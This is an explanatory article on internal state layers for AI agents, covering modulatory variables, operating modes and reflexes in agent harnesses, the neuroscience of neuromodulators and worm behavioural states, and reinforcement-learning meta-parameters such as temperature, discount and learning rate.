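# Internal state layers for AI agents: neuromodulator-like variables, operating modes and reflexes

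## What is a state layer, and how does it differ from the policy beneath it?

A state layer is a small component added to an AI agent's policy that keeps a few variables of its own from one moment to the next. An agent here means any system that repeatedly observes and acts, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that edits code. The policy is the learned function, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into actions or text. The policy still chooses each action, but the state layer changes the conditions under which it works, such as how random its choices are or which actions the surrounding software will carry out. Designers take the idea partly from animals, whose brains release neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter many circuits at once), and partly from older robots that ran fixed reflexes alongside slower planning.

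In an agent built on a language model, a state layer usually lives in the harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and loops its calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) also include retries, approval gates and credential handling in the harness. They argue that a test result should be attributed to the whole configured system (model, harness, environment and the user who delegates the task), since changing the harness can change the outcome while the model's weights stay the same. So if an agent improves after someone adds a state layer, the policy beneath it may be unchanged.

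### An agent that keeps retrying

Suppose a coding agent calls a tool and leaves out a required argument. The harness runs the call, receives an error, appends both to the transcript and calls the model again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes this loop as

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

where C is the context that the model reads, a is its action, o is the resulting observation, and ⊕ means "append". One would expect the error message to make the same call less likely. Gumaan tested six small instruction-tuned models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and found the opposite. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the effect (83%) came from the mere presence of the call's text in the context, where the model can copy it.

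Larger models loop as well. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, and reports loops in Qwen, Llama and Gemini agents. On CodeGym, a benchmark of many-step tool tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one, though harder tasks could well cause both the loops and the failures. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports identical calls on three or more consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's.

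Here is a simple state layer for the coding agent, invented for illustration. The harness keeps a number called strain, which starts at 0, moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each failed call and a fifth of the way back towards 0 after each success. Rising strain makes the model's choices slightly more random. Above 0.5 the harness switches the agent into a "diagnose" mode with read-only tools. And whatever the strain, the harness refuses any call that has already failed three times in identical form. These parts correspond to the ingredients that recur throughout the literature:

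| Ingredient | Timescale | Possible values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulatory variable (strain) | Drifts over many steps | A continuous range | Many parts of the agent's processing at once, by degree |
| Operating mode ("diagnose") | Holds for a stretch of steps, then switches | A handful | A whole set of rules, permissions or parameters |
| Reflex (the refusal) | Acts within one step | Usually two: fires or does not | One specific response, before the policy deliberates |

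Real designs mix these categories. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), modulators "configure the style of cognition rather than its content", and a "teaching mode" is a name for one combination of them: high resolution level, moderate dominance and elevated focus. A mode that withdraws write access is different, because no combination of style settings can remove a permission. Some controllers use variables, modes and reflexes together. In *Gubernaut*, Sharma (2026) combines a running arousal number, a few named postures and an instant trigger for hostile messages.

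### How the state changes, and why a fixed prompt is different

Nearly every state layer fits one general form:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), m(t))

a(t) ~ π( · | o(t), g(s(t)) )

Here s is the layer's state, m holds the latest measurements, and f is the update rule. The policy π then draws an action based on the observation o and a signal g(s), the part of the state the designer exposes to it. For the coding agent, f is s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.2 × (m(t) − s(t)), with m equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Four failures in a row raise strain to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and then 0.59, so the agent enters "diagnose" on the fourth. If the designer sets the exit threshold at 0.3, leaving takes four straight successes. Using different thresholds for entering and leaving, called hysteresis, stops the agent from switching back and forth between modes when strain hovers around 0.5.

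The measurements come from an appraiser, the component that turns an event or message into numbers. The appraiser can be a single line of code for a failed tool call, but for a conversation it has to be a word list or another model, and its mistakes directly affect the state.

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gives a full set of update equations for the conversational case. The state is three numbers for mood: valence (how positive), arousal and dominance. A word-list sentiment scorer supplies the measurements, and the prompt passes the numbers on to a language model with 7 billion parameters. To give the mood inertia, Subaharan adds a velocity u:

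u(t+1) = μu(t) + (1 − μ)(m(t) − s(t))

s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t+1)

A larger μ makes the mood change direction more slowly. In a scripted 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, valence recovered to above zero in all five runs at μ = 0 and all five at μ = 0.8, but in none at μ = 0.95. It also never did so in a control with no stored state, but the control's valence stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from. These results are thin evidence about behaviour because the outcome is the state variable itself, which the equations largely fix.

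A state layer differs from a fixed system prompt in that its state carries over from one call to the next and can change along the way. A language model on its own is a memoryless function from prompt to answer, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, so anything that lasts between calls has to come back in through the next prompt. A line such as "stay calm" comes back in the same form every time, so g in the notation above is a constant and cannot build up under repeated provocation or fade once the provocation stops. Sharma makes this argument for a stateful controller, although the direct comparison with a fixed instruction was still only planned when the paper appeared.

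The argument needs qualifying, because the transcript is state too. A fixed prompt could include the instruction "after three failures, stop and investigate", and the model could count the failures in its own history. The difference is where the counting happens, and language models count unreliably. The record does matter. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest completed call from the history of an agent running on Qwen3-8B, the agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, against 3.3% with the record in place. But over whole tasks with summarised histories, a quarter of runs still repeated a call that appeared word for word in the context. A counter in code survives summarisation and doesn't depend on the model reading its history correctly. A fair test of whether a much stronger model needs one would give agents with and without the counter the same transcript and a well-written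 prompt.

### Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Much of the older work on state layers concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy using a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. The value of a situation x, written V(x), is the total future reward the agent predicts from there, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A repair that earns a reward of 1 after ten steps is worth about 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 at γ = 0.99, so γ can determine whether a long repair looks worth starting.

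The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how wrong a prediction turned out to be:

δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x)

where r is the reward just received and x′ is the new situation. Say the coding agent predicted 0.6, its call failed with no reward, and the new situation has value 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.27 − 0.6 = −0.33. Learning then shifts V(x) by some fraction of that error, and the fraction is the learning rate.

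Temperature controls how randomly the agent chooses among actions. If the policy gives each action a score z, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2, and roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is 0 bits when one action is certain, 1 bit when two actions are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits for the 0.9/0.1 split. The learning rate, discount factor and temperature are single numbers that each affect the whole agent, so the neuroscientist Kenji Doya could propose that particular neuromodulators play these roles in the brain.

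### Five places where the signal can enter

After defining a state, a designer still has to choose what to connect it to. This choice matters at least as much as the update rule, because each connection lets the state change some things but not others.

The learning update is the slowest route and the most lasting. A signal that scales the reward or the learning rate changes the policy's weights, so its effects remain after the signal ends. In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026), a homeostatic regulator (one that returns a variable to a target range) acts on the model's internal variables during training, and a separate controller takes over at run time. This route does nothing for an agent whose weights stay fixed between calls, as they do in most deployed language models. Chen and colleagues used no state layer, but their results illustrate what changing the weights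 can do. Training Qwen3-8B on its own loops cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%. Task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, though for the larger Qwen3-32B it rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Sampling parameters, mainly temperature, take effect immediately and add no overhead. They can make a rarely chosen action more common, but they never change which action has the highest score, and they cannot supply an idea the policy lacks. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage instead of writing word by word. Agents repeated actions more often at lower temperatures in 21 of 24 comparisons, but fewer repeats did not reliably come with better task performance.

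A layer can use the prompt to pass the policy anything that words can express, including facts, instructions and the state itself, but it cannot make the policy comply. Gumaan let a model with 0.5 billion parameters act freely on 24 tasks, always choosing its most probable output. Under the standard harness, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Adding a "do not repeat" instruction lowered this to 24%, a difference that could easily be chance at this sample size. Task success rose from 42% to 58% with the same instruction, and Gumaan declines to explain why. Deleting the failed call from the transcript instead raised exact repeats to 80%, because it restored the context that had produced the failure.

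A state layer can also act inside the network. Activation steering adds a chosen direction v to the model's internal activity a at some network layer, a → a + λv, where λ sets the strength. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as graded and reversible, which suits a slowly varying state. The paper adds that too large a λ makes the text less coherent, and that no formal theory yet predicts which behaviours steering can produce. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a hosted service generally don't give.

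Last, the harness can use a gate to block certain actions. A gate is the only one of the five that can guarantee an action will not happen, provided the code recognises the action, but it does not change the policy's tendency to attempt it. When Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with a blocker that refused repeated calls, the model still proposed a call it had already executed in 71.3% of tasks, against 69.8% without the blocker. Their training method lowered that to 13.6%. Gumaan placed the gate earlier, where the model generates text, so that it could not write strings that had previously failed. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 8%, but the model made new mistakes instead, and task success stayed at 42%.

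### Why designers want a separate layer

The most common reason for adding a state layer is to let an agent adapt without retraining. A layer that works through the prompt, the sampling parameters or a gate avoids retraining by design, but evidence is needed to show that it helps the agent adapt. Gumaan's gate, for example, worked exactly as intended but did not make the agent better at its task.

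Designers also claim that a slowly changing state keeps an agent stable, so a single bad message won't abruptly change its manner. But the same slowness can keep the agent in an old state after the conversation has changed. In Subaharan's high-inertia setting, the mood variable never came back above zero, even though the conversation had turned friendly eleven turns before the end.

The third claim is that a state layer is readable, since a handful of numbers with a published update rule is far easier to follow than the activity of a neural network. Sharma's controller logs its inputs, state and chosen posture on every turn, so an outsider can recompute the whole sequence. The rule is deterministic, but its inputs come from an appraiser that is a language model, whose readings can vary. The log shows which posture the controller sent to the policy, but checking whether the policy followed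 it requires examining the policy's output.

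## What do neuromodulators, behavioural states and reflexes do in animals?

Most signals between nerve cells pass quickly from one cell to the next. One cell releases a chemical into a synaptic gap tens of nanometres wide, and receptors on the next cell open ion channels, all within about a millisecond. Neuromodulators, which include dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), mostly spread more widely. Relatively few cells release them, and the molecules drift to any receptor within reach, where they change how strongly the receiving cell responds to its other inputs. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) reports that in one part of the cortex the average distance from a serotonin release point to a receptor is about 8 micrometres, hundreds of times the width of a synaptic gap.

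In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, three pairs of neurons release serotonin and more than 100 neurons are thought to carry receptors for it (Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues, *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System*). Most of these receptors act slowly, by starting a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. The review *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* puts the duration of the effects at seconds, minutes or longer. But Özçete and colleagues describe acetylcholine triggering activity in nearby dopamine fibres within a few milliseconds, without a conventional synapse.

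A simple model shows what it means to change how strongly a neuron responds. Let the neuron's output be

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Gx))

where x is the net input and G is the gain. At G = 1, inputs of +1 and −1 produce outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. At G = 3 the same inputs produce 0.95 and 0.05. An input of 0 gives 0.5 in both cases, so the modulator has no message of its own here and only sharpens the cell's response to what it receives. For an agent choosing between two actions, G plays the same role as the inverse of the temperature.

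Neuromodulatory cells fire in two patterns. Tonic firing is slow and fairly steady, while phasic firing comes in short bursts. Özçete and colleagues give tonic rates of 0.2 to 10 spikes per second for dopamine neurons, and bursts of 3 to 10 spikes at more than 10 per second. They argue that each release is a concentrated puff that disperses within milliseconds, and that the apparently constant background of dopamine is probably an artefact of instruments that average over large volumes and long periods. On this account, the tonic level should not be treated as a slow variable stored in the fluid. In their model, a burst has a wider effect because puffs from many release sites overlap and reach receptors that a single puff would miss.

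### What the chemicals might signal

The best-known result concerns dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from individual dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a light or sound preceded a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light or sound instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due.

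The TD error δ (reward plus next value, minus predicted value) reproduces this pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before learning, the animal predicts nothing, so the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the cue arrives without warning and raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the cue. The juice then gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The dip when juice is missing is the strongest evidence here for the TD account, because a cell that simply responded to pleasant events would not be expected to go quiet when nothing happened.

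The recordings show that dopamine neurons' firing matches the prediction error, but they don't by themselves prove that learning depends on it. Dopamine also does more than signal prediction errors. It has a large role in movement, and losing dopamine neurons causes the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, which a pure teaching signal would not explain.

Noradrenaline comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) bases its adaptive gain theory largely on recordings from monkeys that had to respond to a rare visual target and ignore other images. When a monkey did well, its locus coeruleus neurons fired at a moderate background rate, with a burst for each target. When the background rate was high, the bursts were weak and the monkey responded to more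 of the wrong images.

In this theory, a burst briefly raises gain just after the animal has identified the target, which helps it complete the response. High tonic firing raises gain continuously, including for things unrelated to the task, so the animal performs worse but is more likely to notice something better to do. The companion paper *Adaptive gain and the role of the locus coeruleus-norepinephrine system* links the switch from bursts to high tonic firing to the task's declining utility. In the theory, two frontal areas of the brain track costs and rewards. A brief lapse in a task that has been rewarding should strengthen the bursts, whereas a long decline should bring on high tonic firing.

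In the adaptive gain theory, exploration comes from a high gain that is no longer tied to the task. Someone building an agent could easily get this backwards, because in the formula above a low gain makes choices more random. Much of the evidence for the theory is correlational and comes from a small number of monkeys. More recent work suggests that different locus coeruleus cells serve different brain regions, so even this tiny nucleus may not send the same signal to the whole brain.

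Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a cue, such as a forecast that is right only 60% of the time. Unexpected uncertainty arises when outcomes are so surprising that the rule has probably changed. In their model, both chemicals make the brain rely less on what it already believes and more on new sensory evidence.

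The two quantities have to interact, because a surprise means less when the cue was never reliable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rule has changed, and that after a change the cue would be right half the time. If the cue is normally right 90% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001 under the old rule and 0.5³ = 0.125 under a new one, so after three failures Bayes' rule puts the probability of a change at 87%. If the cue is normally right only 60% of the time, the same three failures bring that probability to 9%. The strain variable in the coding agent described earlier does not account for this, because three failures raise it by the same amount whether the tool is dependable or flaky. Yu and Dayan's evidence for their theory was a model of an attention task that reproduced the results of earlier drug experiments, not a direct measurement of the chemicals.

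In the fourth proposal, Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan suggested in 2002 that serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent and carries prediction errors about punishment. Dopamine neurons have a low background firing rate, so their firing can't drop far enough to signal much about how bad a disappointment was. In their model, the background level of serotonin tracks the long-run average reward, and that of dopamine tracks the long-run average punishment.

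Later experiments fit this poorly. In *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, mice learned that one of two sounds preceded a reward, and serotonin in the striatum (a deep brain region involved in choosing actions) rose more during that sound than during the other. A difference between two eight-second sounds looks too quick to be the rise in background serotonin that the theory predicts when long-run average reward increases. *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* reports that mice will work to stimulate their own serotonin neurons, although the result varied between mouse strains and between laboratories. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013), which Dayan also co-wrote, reports that a drug that raises dopamine and one that acts on serotonin had different but not opposite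 effects on action learning.

### Two behavioural states in a worm

The signals described so far vary by degree, but animals also have states that switch abruptly. On a lawn of bacteria, the worm *C. elegans* alternates between roaming, in which it moves quickly and turns little, and dwelling, in which it moves slowly and turns often within a small area. Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009), in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior*, showed that the time a worm spends in each state depends on how much food is around and what it has eaten before.

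Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, measured roaming and dwelling in 350 normal worms. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that inferred each worm's unobserved state from its speed and turning. Dwelling times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 482 seconds, so a dwelling worm has about a 12% chance of stopping in the next minute, however long it has already been dwelling. Roaming times were less uniform, with about 85% of bouts averaging 75 seconds and the rest averaging about 520 seconds.

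A screen of 57 mutant strains suggested that two chemicals have opposite effects on roaming and dwelling. Worms without MOD-1, a serotonin receptor, dwelt for shorter periods and roamed for longer. Worms without the receptor for PDF, a neuropeptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule), did the reverse. To test causation, Flavell and colleagues used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Activating the serotonin neurons for one minute caused 70% of roaming worms to start dwelling, compared with 19% of controls, and the dwelling continued after the activation ended. Mimicking PDF's effect for one minute inside the cells that carry its receptor caused 77% of dwelling worms to start roaming, compared with 11% of controls.

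I find no better clue to the division of labour than the worms that lacked both receptors.

They still roamed and dwelt, but only for short periods. Serotonin and PDF can therefore start and prolong a state, but other circuitry, which Flavell and colleagues did not identify, produces the two states themselves.

Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, then looked at why the states last. They recorded ten types of neuron at once in freely moving worms. NSM, a neuron that releases serotonin, became active on average 23 seconds before dwelling began, and longer bouts of its activity went with longer dwelling. NSM and the neurons that promote roaming inhibit each other, so whichever side is active suppresses the other and so stays active.

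Damage to the two sides of this loop had different effects. In worms that could not make serotonin, NSM's bouts of activity became much shorter. In worms without the PDF receptor, NSM and a roaming neuron were often active together, and the worms frequently moved at speeds between those typical of the two states. Mutual inhibition thus makes a state persist and keeps the two states from mixing. Loops of this kind can also produce hysteresis, in which an input strong enough to hold the animal in a state may be too weak to put it there.

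Mammals seem to switch between sleep and waking with little time half asleep. In the "flip-flop" model developed by Clifford Saper and colleagues, this happens because sleep-promoting neurons and arousal neurons inhibit each other. Neurons that release the neuropeptide orexin stabilise waking. People with the most typical form of narcolepsy have lost most of these neurons. They sleep about as much per day as other people but move between sleep and waking far more often, as expected if orexin stabilises waking but doesn't produce it.

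### Reflexes with adjustable gain

A reflex is faster than any of this because its path is short and already in place. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches slightly, and sensors in the muscle send a signal to the spinal cord. There the sensory fibres connect directly to motor neurons that make the same muscle contract. Other branches of these fibres act through one extra neuron to inhibit the opposing muscle, so it doesn't resist. The thigh muscle responds within a few hundredths of a second, before the brain could choose a response.

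The brain can still change the reflex's gain, the size of the response to a given stretch. It can make the muscle sensors more sensitive, weaken the sensory signal before it reaches the motor neuron, or bring the motor neuron closer to firing. Charles Capaday and Richard Stein showed in 1986 that an electrically triggered version of this reflex in the human calf is weaker during walking than during standing, even when the muscle is equally active. A full-strength reflex would interfere with each step, because stretching the calf is a normal part of walking.

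Startle is a defensive reflex. A sudden loud noise makes a rat flinch within about a hundredth of a second. The signal travels along a short chain of neurons from the ear through the lower brainstem to the muscles. If the rat has learned that a light predicts a shock, the same noise produces a bigger flinch while the light is on. Damage to the amygdala, a region involved in learned fear, removes this increase but leaves the basic startle intact. A faint sound about a tenth of a second before the loud one makes the flinch smaller.

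Neuromodulators can also change a reflex with repeated use. *Habituation as an adaptive shift in response strategy mediated by neuropeptides* describes worms in which light repeatedly activated ASH, a sensory neuron that triggers backward escape. The escape response weakened with repetition, but the worms' general movement became more vigorous. Signalling by PDF, the peptide that also prolongs roaming, contributed to both changes, and so helped the worms switch responses rather than simply stop reacting.

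### Why one label per chemical fails

Neuromodulators don't have the fixed meanings that designers often want to give them, such as reward for dopamine or patience for serotonin. This is mainly because a chemical's effect depends on the receptor that detects it. Özçete and colleagues note that the two families of dopamine receptor mostly act through different internal signalling proteins, one of which generally promotes a pathway that the other suppresses. Mammals have 14 subtypes of serotonin receptor. *The Serotonin 1B Receptor Modulates Striatal Activity Differentially Based on Behavioral Context* (Ng, Sharma and Nautiyal, 2026) reports that one part of the mouse striatum contains nearly all of them, and that removing a single subtype had different effects on neural activity depending on what the mouse was doing.

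Dag and colleagues studied the problem more completely than anyone could in a mammal. They bred worms with every combination of the six known serotonin receptors, 64 strains in all, and used light to make NSM release serotonin. Three of the receptors could slow the worm down, and the other three mainly altered their effects. Worms with only MOD-1 stayed slow for as long as the release continued, so MOD-1 in effect responds to the level of serotonin. SER-4 in effect responds to how fast that level changes, because worms with only this receptor slowed briefly when release rose suddenly but did not respond when it rose gradually.

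The receptors' effects did not simply add up either. Dag and colleagues could explain 72% of the variation in slowing across strains with a model that gave each receptor a fixed contribution, but they needed 18 interaction terms to reach 90%. Hunger could also reverse a receptor's role. In some strains, removing SER-5 made well-fed worms slow down more and fasted worms slow down less.

Serotonin's effect may also depend on which neuron releases it. The review *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions through biogenic amine-mediated modulation* says that serotonin from NSM promotes dwelling through MOD-1, while serotonin from another neuron, ADF, promotes roaming through SER-5. Flavell and colleagues found no effect on exploration when they removed either ADF's serotonin or SER-5, so the ADF route may affect roaming only under some conditions.

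Several chemicals can also share one function. Flavell and colleagues list orexin, histamine, noradrenaline and serotonin as promoters of waking in mammals. In fruit flies, however, serotonin promotes sleep, so a label such as "wake-promoting" that is right for one species could be wrong for another.

Finally, the effect depends on what the circuit is already doing. When Ji and colleagues stimulated a sensory processing neuron called AIA, roaming worms slowed within seconds, while dwelling worms gradually sped up. Eve Marder and others have studied this dependence for decades in the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Different modulators can make the same circuit produce different rhythms. One of them, the peptide proctolin, speeds up a slow rhythm but has little effect on a fast one. Marder's group also found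 in computer models that very different combinations of cell properties can produce almost the same rhythm, so two animals that behave alike may respond differently to the same dose of a modulator.

### What carries over to an engineered layer

The way the parts are arranged survives these objections. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues showed in simulation that a single number can change the behaviour of a whole network. They trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, to respond to a stimulus in one way normally and in another way when a multiplier halved every connection weight. The networks learned both behaviours. When the multiplier acted on a separate tenth of the network for each task, one network could learn nine tasks. But the networks were trained with the multiplier,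 so these results give no reason to expect that scaling the weights of a network trained without it would produce useful behaviour.

Calibration was a problem even under these controlled conditions. Tsuda and colleagues trained 29 networks on the same task with a full-strength multiplier of 9, then tried intermediate values. The value that produced half the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5. As the multiplier increased, some networks changed gradually while others switched almost at once. A setting tuned on one policy may therefore have too weak or too strong an effect on another, even if the two perform equally well without the multiplier and at full strength.

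The receptor experiments suggest that a designer should specify how each part of an agent reads a shared variable, as well as how the variable updates. In the coding agent, the sampling temperature could depend on the level of strain while an alarm responds to a sudden rise in strain, much as MOD-1 and SER-4 respond to different features of the same serotonin signal. A slow variable can also adjust how easily a reflex is triggered without delaying the reflex, as in the startle response.

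Worms without serotonin and PDF receptors still dwell, so it would be misleading to call serotonin "the dwelling signal" on the basis of the optogenetic results alone. Similarly, if an agent keeps switching between careful and exploratory behaviour after a designer disables the variable meant to control this, the switching has another source, perhaps the policy or the transcript the agent reads.

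## How can a few global numbers change a reinforcement learning agent?

Every reinforcement learning program has settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, that its designer picks before learning starts, usually by trial and error. Researchers call them hyperparameters or meta-parameters because they control how the agent learns and are not part of what it learns. Kenji Doya thought that this reliance on human tuning kept most learning robots in the laboratory, whereas even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without help. He suggested that neuromodulator systems do the tuning in animals. He set out the idea in a short 1999 conference abstract, *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, but later work mostly cites his longer 2002 paper, *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*.

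### Doya's four numbers

The proposal needs only three equations:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The first two are the TD error and the learning update introduced earlier, with α as the learning rate. The third, called softmax, is the earlier rule for choosing actions. It uses each action's value Q(a) as that action's score and the inverse temperature β in place of 1/T, so a high β makes choices less random. Doya proposed that dopamine carries δ, serotonin sets γ, noradrenaline sets β and acetylcholine sets α. Dopamine differs from the other three because δ is a signal that the agent recomputes at every step, while γ, β and α are settings.

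Suppose three actions have values 1.0, 0.8 and 0. At β = 1 the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. At β = 10 the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0. Only the differences between values matter, and β multiplies them, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every value by ten at β = 1 gives the same probabilities as β = 10 with the original values. A β that produces sensible exploration in one game can make the agent almost always pick the highest-valued action in a game that scores in hundreds, or choose nearly at random in one with much smaller scores.

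Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now or 10 after 20 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the delayed reward is worth 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.9, it is worth about 1.2, so the agent takes the 2. The preference changes at roughly γ = 0.92. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives a rule of thumb for a goal n steps away, γ = 1 − 1/n, which comes to 0.95 for 20 steps.

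A drawback of setting γ very close to 1 is that a single reward has little effect on the TD error. With a steady reward of 1 per step, the predicted value is about 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 but 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The TD error is then mostly the difference between two large predictions.

A higher learning rate makes an agent adapt faster but forget older experiences sooner. An agent with learning rate α in effect averages over its last 1/α experiences. If the true value of an action jumps from 0 to 1, an agent with α = 0.1 needs 22 tries to move its estimate nine tenths of the way, while one with α = 0.01 needs about 230. However, a lucky streak misleads the slower agent much less easily.

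The evidence that brains follow this mapping is mixed. OIST cites experiments in which activating serotonin neurons made animals persist longer for delayed rewards, which fits a role in discounting. It also cites work that links serotonin to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. An engineer can use the equations either way, because they don't depend on which chemical controls which parameter.

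### Numbers that act on learning, and numbers that act on behaviour

Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the second equation is no longer used, so α and any multiplier on δ have no effect. The inverse temperature still has an effect because it appears in the rule that picks the action.

The discount factor is harder to adjust, because the agent's stored values depend on the γ it learned with. An agent that learned at γ = 0.95 has stored a value of 3.6 for waiting and 2 for taking the reward now. Lowering γ to 0.9 doesn't change those values, so the agent keeps waiting. Only further learning would bring the 3.6 down to 1.2. In Doya's 1999 version, the agent computes r + γV(s′) when it chooses, so lowering γ has an immediate effect, but only the next step is discounted more heavily. The value of waiting falls from 3.6 to 3.4, still well above 2, so the agent's decision doesn't change.

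For a state layer, this distinction matters more than which chemicals the variables are named after. To make an agent cautious within a second, a designer has to connect the state to something that the policy reads or the software applies when the agent selects an action.

### Three gains in two games

The study that most directly turns these ideas into "moods" is by Dario Fumarola and Jin Tan Ruan of Amazon Web Services, and dates from 2025. Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, started from an actor–critic agent. This is a network with two outputs: the actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts value. They then added three scalars to its learning rule:

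r′ = r − k_risk · ρ(s′)

δ = r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)

critic: w ← w + α · k_DA · δ · ∇V(s)

actor: θ ← θ + α · [k_DA · δ · ∇log π(a|s) + k_ent · ∇H]

Here ρ is a hand-coded danger signal, H is the entropy of the action probabilities, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that would increase a quantity. The dopamine gain k_DA multiplies the TD error. The other two scalars are named after serotonin. k_risk sets the penalty for being near a hazard, and k_ent sets the actor's reward for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Setting (k_DA, k_risk, k_ent) to (1, 0, 0) gives ordinary learning.

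Fumarola and Ruan tried all 36 combinations of four k_DA values (0.5, 1, 2 and 4), three k_ent values and three k_risk values. They trained the agent with each combination for 50,000 episodes under five random seeds, resetting the weights between runs. In evaluation episodes, the agent always took its most probable action and did not learn.

One environment, Pac-Mind, is a 20 × 20 maze with pellets and four ghosts, where touching a ghost ends the episode and subtracts 100 points. Baseline agents reached a return (total reward per episode) of about 134. Agents with k_DA = 4 overtook the baseline after about 11,800 episodes and levelled off at 155. Agents with both serotonin scalars at their highest started slowly and levelled off at about 124. The project page, *Mood Swings*, lists collision rates of 2.1% for the baseline, 4.2% for k_DA = 4 and 0.7% for the highest serotonin setting. Across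 all 36 settings, those with higher returns also tended to have more collisions (a rank correlation of 0.91).

The second environment, MiniHack HazardRooms, has lava that kills the agent, spikes, and an amulet to find. The same pattern appeared there:

| Setting (k_DA, k_ent, k_risk) | Return | Death rate | Episode length | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 0, 0) | 94 | 4.1% | 1,720 | 0.61 |
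| High dopamine gain (4, 0, 0) | 116 | 12.3% | 1,490 | 0.45 |
| High serotonin (1, 0.05, 1) | 85 | 1.3% | 2,370 | 0.88 |
| Mixed (4, 0.05, 1) | 105 | 4.9% | 1,980 | 0.66 |

The reported 95% intervals around the death rates extend at most 0.7 percentage points on either side, so variation between seeds probably doesn't explain the differences. But the returns are hard to reconcile with the rules of the game. Fumarola and Ruan describe a single amulet worth 100 points and mention no other positive reward. If each episode offers that amulet once, an agent that dies in 12.3% of episodes, losing 100 points each time, can average at most about 75 points, but they report 116. Perhaps the amulet reappears, or the agents had another source of reward that the manuscript omits. Until this is resolved, the returns are best used only to rank the agents.

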